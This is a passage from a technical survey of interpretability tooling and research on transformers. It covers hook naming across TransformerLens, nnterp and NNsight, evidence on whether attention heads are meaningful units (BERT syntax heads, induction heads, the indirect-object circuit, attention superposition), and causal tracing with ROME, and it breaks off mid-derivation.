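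TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also mistakenly lists `attn.hook_out` as both the output of attention and the residual stream after attention. These are different vectors, since the stream also contains everything that was there before attention. The library's table of aliases gives the correct location for the stream after attention, which is the input to the second layer normalisation. A researcher who used `attn.hook_out` to patch the stream would patch only what attention had added.

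### Other names for the same places

NNsight, a rival library, instead uses the names in each model's own code. GPT-2's layers are in `transformer.h` and Llama's are in `model.model.layers`, so a script written for one fails on the other. *NNsight and NDIF* describes the library together with a service that lets researchers run experiments remotely on large shared models.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames the parts of more than 50 model variants to a common scheme. The scheme is close to Llama's own, with `layers`, each containing `self_attn` and `mlp`, followed by `ln_final` and `lm_head`. The original names remain available underneath. The following table compares the three libraries on GPT-2 small:

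| Place in layer 5 | TransformerLens, old | TransformerLens 3.0 | nnterp | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` | `layers_input[5]` | `transformer.h[5].input` |
| Stream leaving the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `layers_output[5]` | `transformer.h[5].output` |
| Queries of the heads | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` | No accessor | Part of `transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output` |
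| Outputs of the heads before $W_O$ | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` | No accessor | `transformer.h[5].attn.c_proj.input` |

Dumas also had to standardize what each name returned, because the same name could return different kinds of object. In many models a layer used to return a tuple, a short list whose first item was the activation. From version 4.54 of the Hugging Face library, the layers of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models returned the activation itself. Code that still took the first item would then get the activation for only the first text in the batch. It could produce wrong results without raising an error, and Dumas reports that the change caused such bugs in many experiments. With nnterp, `layers_output[5]` gives the activation whichever form the model returns. The nnterp library also runs checks whenever it loads a model, and these caught the change on the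 first day.

The 2025 paper listed queries, keys, values, the neuron activations inside MLPs, and the scores of expert routers as still to be added. A router selects which of several small MLPs should process a token. Version 1.3.0 of nnterp still lists queries, keys and values as next steps. Its users can read and change attention patterns in most supported models, but they have no ready-made name for a single head's output. They can get that output through NNsight if they know where the original code stores it.

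The fashionable unit is therefore easier to work with in some libraries than in others. TransformerLens makes heads easy to change, while nnterp makes it easier to work with whole layers and the stream between them. Neither library prevents a researcher from working with unnamed groups. An NNsight example in the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* uses ten neurons from layers 12 to 16 of a Llama model. The researcher had to know which neurons to use, but could then list them by number and handle them all in a short loop, without naming the group.

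The library graphpatch names even the individual steps of a model's calculation, such as `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the eighteenth layer's MLP. Few people would probably study that multiplication just because it has a name.

### Names for parts that a model lacks

Language models differ in design, so comparing them helps to distinguish names that reflect a model's architecture from names that come from the naming standard. If the software uses a standard name in a model that lacks the corresponding part, the name came from the standard.

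GPT-2 doesn't quite match the standard, since its code uses one wide matrix to compute queries, keys and values instead of a separate matrix for each. TransformerLens splits the matrix and gives each piece its usual name. The split loses nothing, because the three sets of weights have separate roles in the mathematics however the code stores them.

OPT, a family of models from Meta, is a similar case. Each block has the two matrices of an ordinary MLP, but they sit directly in the block instead of in a container called MLP. The container is missing only because of how programmers organised the code. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes a placeholder that supplies it, so `mlp.in` and `mlp.out` lead to the two matrices. The placeholder can't compute anything, and trying to run it causes an error.

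Google's Gemma 3n is more awkward because it carries a stack of four vectors at each position instead of one residual stream. Each layer does its main computation on one of the four, the active stream, and steps that take less compute update the stack before and after the layer, according to a comment in the source code of vLLM, a library for running models. TransformerLens' adapter for Gemma 3n (in the module `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n`) uses a special kind of block to handle this.

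In that block, `hook_in` returns the whole stack of four streams, while `hook_resid_pre` returns only the active one. In GPT-2, both names refer to the same vector. An old patching script that uses `hook_resid_pre` will therefore replace only one of the four streams when run on Gemma 3n. If the model's answer doesn't change, the information may have survived in the other three. The sweep would still produce a normal-looking grid of layers and positions, with no sign that three streams were left out.

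Names are even more misleading in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. `hook_post` returns the neuron activations in an ordinary MLP, but according to the same TransformerLens reference, it is an alias for the output of the whole layer in the mixture-of-experts wrapper.

A script that ranks neurons by their activity at `hook_post` could therefore rank coordinates of the layer's output instead, which, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything individually. Checking the vector's length would usually reveal the mistake. Unlike nnterp, the TransformerLens wrapper has a separate hook for the router's scores, so it names the new component even though the name `hook_post` is misleading here.

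### An attention matrix for a model without attention

Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each token, it weakens the old summary slightly and adds new information, so it never computes attention scores between pairs of tokens. TransformerLens can nevertheless calculate an attention matrix for it.

The calculation has a sound mathematical basis. For one number in the input, and leaving out the other steps in the layer, the model computes

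$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\cdot h_t+D x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the summary, $a_t$ sets how much of the old summary remains, and $y_t$ is the output. The model computes the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from the text, while $D$ is a fixed number. Substituting each summary into the next gives

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}M_{ij}\,x_j+D x_i,\qquad M_{ij}=(a_{j+1}\cdots a_i)\,(C_i\cdot B_j)\,\Delta_j$$

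The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. $C_i$ acts as a query, $B_j$ as a key and $x_j$ as a value. If the summary fades by half at each step and every other factor is 1, the third token gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the first, second and third tokens.

These weights add up to 1.75, whereas the weights in a transformer's attention pattern always add up to 1. They can also be negative, because there is no softmax. By default the library leaves out $\Delta_j$ to make the matrix look more like attention, but the user can restore it to get the exact formula. "Attends twice as much" may therefore mean different things for the two kinds of matrix.

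A transformer computes its attention pattern during the run, so a researcher can change an entry and see the effect. Mamba-2 never computes the matrix $M$. The library calculates it afterwards from stored activations, so it can help a researcher understand a run, but changing it has no effect on the model.

The comparison may also draw attention away from other aspects of the model. *Mamba-3 Part 1* attributes the three main changes in the next version to older research on control theory and state-space models, and says that other ways of interpreting recurrence, such as linear attention (attention without the softmax), "don't easily capture these concepts". This is a rare example of a system's designers blaming a description for hiding useful ideas. But they were promoting their own approach, and they were concerned with designing models rather than explaining them.

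### Names that the developers left out

The developers also removed names that didn't fit. In GPT-J, Pythia and several other models, attention and the MLP both take the stream as it was at the start of the block. In GPT-2, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added its output. If $a$ stands for attention and $m$ for the MLP, each including its normalisation, the two designs compute

$$x+a(x)+m(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x+a(x)+m\big(x+a(x)\big)$$

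respectively. The GPT-2 design has an intermediate vector, $x+a(x)$, which TransformerLens calls `hook_resid_mid`. A researcher could calculate the same sum for Pythia, but no part of Pythia would use it. TransformerLens gives such models their own type of block without that hook, so that anyone who reads the adapter "knows the hook is absent". The old version of the library left the name out as well.

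DeepSeek uses latent attention in models such as V3 and R1. These models compress the residual stream into shorter vectors, then expand one into queries and another into both keys and values. Because the keys have no separate input, the interpretability software's developers left out the hooks for separate query, key and value inputs. The usual $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices are also unavailable. The model still has attention heads, so the hook for their outputs remains.

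State-space models have no attention layers. They move information between tokens with a mixer, which updates a running summary of the tokens so far, and the mixer's output goes into a residual stream as in a transformer. TransformerLens therefore keeps its names for the residual stream and replaces its attention names with `hook_mixer_in` and `hook_mixer_out`. The developers wrote a separate type of block for these models because the standard one has names for attention and MLPs built in.

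State-space models were harder to test. According to the TransformerLens README, the library's standard test suite left them out because it had "transformer-shaped assumptions" about the names and the arrangement of blocks. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for Mamba and Mamba-2 and planned to revisit the standard suite if similar models became a priority or a user asked.

The word "head" has become less exact. In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models, including Qwen3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. GPTBigCode, also listed in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, has one set of keys and values for all the heads in a layer. A researcher can still zero the output of head 3 alone, but patching "the keys of head 3" changes the keys of every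 head in its group, so a result about those keys applies to the whole group.

Some models no longer have the same number of heads in every layer. The number can vary in Laguna, a family of models from Poolside, according to the *release notes* (2026) for a library that supports it. The 2025 patching code in TransformerLens uses a single head count for the whole model and arranges its results in a rectangular grid, so a researcher would have to supply a list of heads to sweep over the heads of such a model.

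### Does the standard impose GPT-2's design?

TransformerLens's own description still calls it a library for "GPT-2 Style language models", and most of its standard names fit GPT-2 best. When a new model differs, someone has to decide whether to reuse an old name or create a new one. Reusing a name keeps existing scripts working, but it can also give a researcher plausible numbers that don't measure what the name suggests, as with the `hook_post` alias and the active stream in Gemma 3n.

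The omitted names are safer. A researcher whose script looks for `hook_resid_mid`, the residual stream between attention and MLP, won't find it in Pythia and then has to learn why. A uniform standard makes such a difference easier to notice, because if every model had its own vocabulary, the missing name would look like one more difference in spelling.

The standard also makes results comparable across models. A researcher who finds something in GPT-2 can run the same test on Llama and Gemma without translating every address by hand, which can introduce errors, as the tuple bug shows. Such comparisons also help show whether a mechanism is distributed. A finding that one head does a job in GPT-2 looks much weaker if the job is spread over many heads in ten other models, and few people would test ten models if each required a new script.

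The misfits are therefore better evidence that names cause mistakes than that names keep researchers from looking for distributed mechanisms. Most names in TransformerLens correspond to real quantities, even the name for the Mamba-2 matrix. The ready-made sweeps probably influence researchers more than the names do, because they make it easy to test one location at a time but leave users to set up tests of combinations themselves.

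Comparing studies that use different libraries could test how much convenience shapes what researchers study. If it matters a great deal, studies that use nnterp should deal more with layers and the residual stream, and studies that use TransformerLens more with heads. People choose a library partly to suit their plans, so the comparison would need to follow the same researchers as they switch libraries. A cleaner test will be possible if nnterp adds its missing accessors for queries, keys and values. Its users can already reach these activations through NNsight, so any rise in studies of them would come mostly from having a convenient name and accessor.

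## Attention heads as units of explanation

The studies that gave heads their functional names mostly looked at one head at a time, but some also found signs that single heads weren't enough.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

The base version of BERT, like GPT-2 small, has twelve layers of twelve heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether any of BERT's 144 heads follow grammatical relations. For each word, they took the word that received the most attention from it as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with linguists' markings of which word depends on which in newspaper text.

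Some of BERT's attention heads picked out relations between words that the model had not been trained to identify. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best simple rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. Head 8-11 linked words like "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the best simple rule. Head 5-4 matched mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% achieved by a rule-based program for that task.

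However, Clark and colleagues chose the best head for each relation, and some of those heads barely beat the simple rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) points out that English words that depend on each other are often adjacent, so a head that always attends to the neighbouring word can be mistaken for a syntactic one. This objection applies to the noun-modifier head but not to the direct-object head.

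No single head was good at grammar in general. The best one found the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier that combined all the heads, weighting each according to the words involved, and it reached 77%. Some of that gain came from information about the words, but they concluded that BERT's knowledge of syntax is distributed across many heads. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), another group suggested in 2019 that even direct objects depend on a combination of heads, though it had only looked at examples. Naming heads therefore didn't stop researchers from considering distributed mechanisms, an idea as old as the first syntactic heads.

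Clark and colleagues also noticed that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a separator token, which marks the end of a passage. In head 8-10, most words other than nouns attended to it. Changing this attention hardly affected BERT's output. A head can't attend to nothing, because softmax weights must add up to one, so it seems to attend to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. They make it harder to tell from an attention map how much a head is doing.

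### Induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found a head with a much more general function in a two-layer toy model and named it the induction head. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. The mechanism has three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at "sat" then contains the information that the token before it was "cat".
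2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches keys at positions that follow an earlier "cat", so the head attends to "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its logit.

The induction mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers, but researchers call only the later one an induction head. Describing the whole mechanism in terms of heads still works well, because each head's function makes sense by itself.

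In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) admitted that the earlier definition had been vague and replaced it with two tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They defined the head by its behaviour because the weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse. Anyone can run these tests on a new model, but a head that passes them may do other things on ordinary text.

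Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had mostly correlations, such as induction heads forming at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improves. They rated this evidence as only medium, which seems fair.

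Two heads can pass the same tests and still behave differently. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two such heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5, on repeated random text. L5H5 gave the predicted token about 0.7 of its attention even if only one preceding token matched. L5H1 gave it less than 0.3 with one match, but over 0.7 with two or more. When Kissane and colleagues altered real examples so that only one token still matched, L5H1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at 0.43.

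In larger models, an induction head's match need not be literal. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in a poem, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

### The named heads of the name task

Wang and colleagues gave a functional name to each class of head in their circuit. In the example where John gives a drink to Mary, the classes are as follows:

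| Name | What the name implies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token head | Copies information from one token to the next | Attends mainly to the preceding token, even in random text |
| Duplicate token head | Detects that a token has appeared before | Attends from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction head | Continues a repeated pattern | Attends from the second "John" to the token after the first |
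| S-inhibition head | Reduces attention to the subject, "John" | Patching its effect on the name movers makes them attend more to the first "John" |
| Name mover head | Copies a name to the output | Its weights copy names over 95% of the time (under 20% for an average head) |
| Negative name mover head | Makes the name it attends to less likely | Its weights do the opposite of copying 98% of the time (12% for an average head) |
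| Backup name mover head | Copies a name if the name movers are missing | Has a large direct effect on the output once the name movers are gone |

The names imply different kinds of claim. A researcher can check "previous token head" by looking at one head's attention pattern. "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads, so it would mean nothing in a model without name movers. "Backup" describes what a head does after researchers damage the model. Wang and colleagues found these backups when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They gave the name "backup" to the eight heads that then had the most influence. The shared name hides differences in how these heads behaved in the undamaged model, where four acted much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

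"Induction head" is misleading in another way. These heads pass the usual tests on random text, but in this circuit they send the S-inhibition heads information about where the first "John" was instead of predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues called this a "position signal" and clearly marked its exact content as an open question. Researchers had only that vague functional name for about a year and a half, until Kissane and colleagues worked out the content in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of whole attention layers. The signal mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this, they patched in outputs from sentences with different names, shifted positions and extra text between the two mentions of the subject, but with the same order around "and". That preserved 93% of the logit difference. Patching from sentences that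 differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved just 43%.

The circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it did worse on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether both changed equally. The two stayed close when whole classes of heads were removed, but the gap grew to as much as 3.09 when a greedy search chose the heads, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The seven names therefore describe well how the circuit normally works, but they are a poor guide to which heads can make up for which others.

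The names also end up on the wrong heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reprints an answer in which GPT-5 lists L7H6 as an S-inhibition head, but Wang and colleagues gave that name to L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.

### Only the sum reaches the residual stream

The outputs of the heads in a layer simply add up. Written out in full, the residual stream at position $i$ after the layer is

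$$x_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}A^{h}_{ij}\,W^{h}_{OV}\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ before the layer (leaving out normalisation), $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^{h}_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Later layers receive only this total. Training therefore rewards a good total, and many different ways of dividing the work among heads can produce the same one.

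Suppose two heads attend to two earlier tokens, a and b. Head 1 gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose also that both heads copy the same kind of information, such as which name a token is, but that head 1 multiplies it by 4/3 and head 2 by −1/3. A head can do this because the numbers in $W_{OV}$ can be of any size and either sign. The combined weights on a and b are then

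$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,(0.8,\;0.2)-\tfrac{1}{3}\,(0.2,\;0.8)=(1,\;0)$$

The layer copies information from a but none from b, although both heads attend to both tokens. A researcher who looked at either head's attention map would see attention divided between the two tokens.

The same two heads can copy a second kind of information at the same time, such as grammatical number. If the multipliers for number are swapped to −1/3 and 4/3, the combined weights are (0, 1), so the layer takes the name from a and the number from b using the same two attention maps. This is a small example of attention superposition, since both computations use both heads.

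Ablation would give a misleading picture of this pair. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly the layer copies the name from a, minus how strongly it copies the name from b. The intact layer scores 1. Without head 2 it scores about 1.07 − 0.27 = 0.8, and without head 1 it scores about −0.07 + 0.27 = 0.2. The researcher would probably call head 1 the "a-mover", treat head 2 as a minor helper, and miss that head 2 keeps b out of the result.

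The sum allows this kind of sharing but doesn't require it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that heads write to small parts of the stream and can easily write to parts that don't overlap. In GPT-2 small, twelve heads of 64 dimensions exactly fill a stream of 768, so the heads in one layer could each write to a separate part, and later layers could tell their outputs apart. But eleven other layers use the same stream, so there isn't enough room for every head in the model to have its own part.

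### Small models that need more than one head

Some computations need at least two heads because attention weights can't be negative. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studied transformers trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which theory predicts the ideal attention pattern. For some settings of the process, the ideal weights alternate between positive and negative. A model with one head learned only part of the predicted solution, while a model with two heads reached it by using one attention pattern as the positive part and the other as the negative.

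*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found something similar in a simplified, symbolic version of the name task. A one-layer model with a single head couldn't solve it, but a model with two heads and the same number of parameters solved it perfectly. One head had an additive role and the other a contrastive one. Heads remain useful units in both of these small models if the researcher describes each by its role in the pair.

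*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues more generally that training pushes a model to spread work over several heads whenever the right output depends on several earlier tokens in a way that isn't a sum of their separate effects. That describes a lot of language, but the evidence comes from toy models.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reported a more systematic test. It used transformers trained on artificial sequences that depend on several independent hidden factors. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate for each factor. *Transformers learn factored representations* had found that transformers store such factors in separate parts of the residual stream, at right angles to each other. One might therefore expect each factor to have its own head, or group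 of heads, too.

Some heads specialised in one factor, but others worked together on a single factor or contributed to several at once. The arrangement depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. It could vary because the correct update for each factor determines only the heads' combined contribution, as in the example with a and b.

The study addresses this with a quantity called effective subspace attention. For one part of the stream, it combines the heads' attention patterns with what each head copies into that part, to measure how much information the layer as a whole moves from one position to another. In the example with a and b, the same kind of calculation turns two blurred maps into (1, 0). In the trained models, it recovered the theoretically predicted contributions even when the individual maps were unreadable.

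The calculation requires specifying which part of the stream to examine. In these artificial models, the researchers knew the hidden factors because they had designed the data, but nobody has a list of the hidden factors in ordinary language. An unreadable head in GPT-2 might belong to a shared circuit, do several unrelated things, or be a poor choice of unit for some other reason, and its attention map alone isn't enough to determine which. The study does show that independent tasks don't guarantee independent heads, even under conditions that seem to favour them.

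### What it costs to tie each feature to one head

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure how much sharing goes on in a real language model. In *Progress on Attention*, they trained a new kind of transcoder, called a multitoken transcoder, on an 18-layer transformer. It imitates an attention layer instead of an MLP, so it also has to move information between positions. It turns the stream at each position into a list of up to 100,000 features, most of them inactive, moves their activity to other positions and converts the result back into a vector.

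The transcoder moves each feature using the attention patterns of the original heads. Every feature has a "head loading vector" with one number for each head in the layer, and the transcoder mixes the patterns in those proportions. The numbers can be negative, so a feature's mix could be 4/3 of one pattern and −1/3 of another.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0) as the unrestricted one. Its features were also harder to interpret, and they attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

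The comparison somewhat favours the free version, because it can do anything the restricted version can by setting all but one of the loadings to zero. If training goes well, it should never do worse. Some of the gap might reflect this extra flexibility, or the difficulty of training a network to pick a single head. The drop in interpretability is harder to explain that way. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition and asked readers to treat the whole report like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They also found signs that features extend across layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations, likewise found that the pieces typically span several heads.

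Many of the features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it, which no single head could do. Jermyn and colleagues weren't sure what this achieves, but suggested that it might detect changes from one token to the next, much as an edge detector in an image model responds to a change in brightness.

The same experiment also supports some of the old names. The transcoder could have spread induction over any heads in the layer, but its induction features relied mainly on heads that researchers already knew as induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. The penalty for using single heads therefore probably varies a lot between behaviours, which the average factor of two to four hides.

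### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

HeadVis, released by Luger and colleagues in May 2026, shows what an attention head does across a wide range of text. Researchers had often named heads based on their behavior in one narrow task. Luger and colleagues re-examined two such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, along with one less familiar head, and got a different result for each.

Earlier work had found that a group of heads helps the model keep track of line width. One of these heads also links the parts of years and of long words. When Luger and colleagues plotted its queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. These behaviours account for most of what the head does, but not all of it. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, but the head attends strongly only up to 1986, and nothing in the attention maps or the features had suggested a cut-off.

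A head that does several unrelated jobs may need to be split into smaller units, even if it does each job without other heads. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers can't tell them apart without information from other neurons. A head can write to many directions, so it can do three unrelated jobs and keep the results separate on its own. *Beyond Components*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, splits single heads along such directions and reports finding independent computations inside them, including in the name task. If that is common, researchers who study whole heads will sometimes mistake several mechanisms for one, which is the opposite of missing a mechanism spread over several heads.

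Another head had a name that was too narrow. Earlier work had called it an answer-selection head because it attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. In general text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model was about to give the sentiment of a sentence or the next speaker's name in a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied that content. The features differed each time, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single, general function. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they can't yet state the function precisely enough to test it on every example.

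The remaining head, which attends to the item that doesn't belong, was the hardest to describe. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. This pattern comes from the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country's vector is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, but the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship, so the country's query points away from its own cities' keys.

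On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one puzzling case, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. No one could have worked this out from the tokens alone or this head alone. Their name for the behaviour, "same-set suppression", accurately describes one thing the head does, and they don't present it as a full account.

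Luger and colleagues wrote that they had "no confirmed example" of attention superposition in a real language model, about a year after Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence for it. Jermyn is an author of both papers. The two statements are compatible because the transcoder results are statistical and show that mixtures of heads describe a layer more compactly. A confirmed example would be a specific behaviour that researchers can't understand from any single head but can understand from several together. The other line-width heads don't count because each can be understood alone, even though they work together.

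The lack of an example could mean that strong superposition is rare, or that tools for viewing one head at a time, such as HeadVis, are bad at finding it. HeadVis's developers say they study heads as a stand-in because nobody yet knows what the true units of attention look like. In this case, at least, the researchers chose the head for convenience, knowing its limits.

### How many heads do only one thing?

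Kissane and colleagues inspected every head in GPT-2 small. They had trained their autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer laid end to end, so they could divide each feature's direction $d_i$ into one piece per head and calculate the share that belongs to head $k$:

$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each head, the researchers read the ten features with the highest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. L10H2, for example, copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and helps complete the random characters in web links. Ablating L10H2 hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

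The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on one person's judgment of which features are related, and ten features may not be enough to show a head's less common roles. The method also picks out the features that belong most clearly to a single head, so it reveals little about how much work heads share. But the 14 candidates suggest that some heads do have only one role.

Results from a larger model are consistent with the 90% figure. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on passages from four novels. It excluded attention sinks and sorted the rest of each head's attention into a set of operations, based on which token received it. The median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention, so naming the head after that operation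 would leave out most of what it does with its attention. This measures where attention goes, not how it affects the output, so a head could still have one important effect and a lot of harmless background activity.

### Testing whether a name holds elsewhere

Researchers often claim that a head "represents addition", for example, after three checks: the behaviour fails without the head, a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the head's activity, and the behaviour recovers when they restore that activity. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, added a fourth check by copying the head's activity into a different prompt. If the head carries the result of the computation, the result should move with it. Across five kinds of computation in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, heads that had passed the first three checks routinely failed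 the fourth. A head can be necessary for addition without containing the answer.

Functional names may also fail to carry over between models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, another ICML paper from 2026, compared models trained from different random starting points. Heads in the middle layers varied the most from run to run, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. This would be expected if training determines the residual stream more tightly than each head's contribution to it. A careful description of a middle-layer head may therefore apply only to the one copy of the model that the researcher studied.

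"Induction head" holds up much better as a category than "answer selection" or "S-inhibition". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used several sets of inputs to search for the circuits that copy repeated text in Pythia models, and identified a core of components that the circuits share. The core included every head that met the criteria for an induction head in Pythia-1b, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads by a test that anyone can repeat on any model. The other two names came from particular tasks, and neither has a comparable test that researchers could run on ordinary text in a new model.

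## Layers and token positions as locations of a mechanism

The residual stream varies less between training runs than single heads do, so it may look like a steadier place to search for a mechanism. Researchers who patch the stream usually draw the results as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. They patch the stream at one position after one layer, shade that cell according to how much the output changes, and repeat this for every cell. For example, GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt has seven tokens, so its grid has 336 cells.

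Both axes reflect real constraints. Layers run in a fixed order, and attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so anything that affects the prediction has to reach the last token by the last layer. But the stream in any cell is a running total,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)}+\sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)}+m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector at position $i$, and $a_i^{(k)}$ and $m_i^{(k)}$ are what the attention and MLP of layer $k$ add there. A strongly shaded cell may hold something that layer $l$ has just computed, or something on its way through from much earlier. (In Gemma 3n, with its stacked residual streams, a cell holds several vectors.)

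Even in a simple case, therefore, patching a location can change the output although the mechanism is elsewhere. Suppose that two prompts differ in one token, that the MLP in layer 5 looks up a fact about this token, and that attention in layer 30 copies the fact to the last position. Patching the residual stream at the token's position restores the answer at every layer before 30. Up to layer 5, this works because the model can still look up the fact, and after that because the stream already contains it. The grid therefore doesn't show where the lookup happens. A separate grid for the MLP outputs would show this, provided that a single MLP performs the lookup.

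### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used grids of both kinds to find out where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
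3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation at one token and layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output.

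Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at the subject token in their corrupted state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring it in higher layers still worked. Holding attention in its corrupted state instead produced no such change. This is better evidence than a shaded cell because it shows that information from the low layers has to pass through later MLPs to contribute to the answer.

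Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This hypothesis specifies the type of component and the token, but only a range of layers. They conjectured that the model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLPs.

To test the idea, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random opening phrases. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". ROME changes the matrix to

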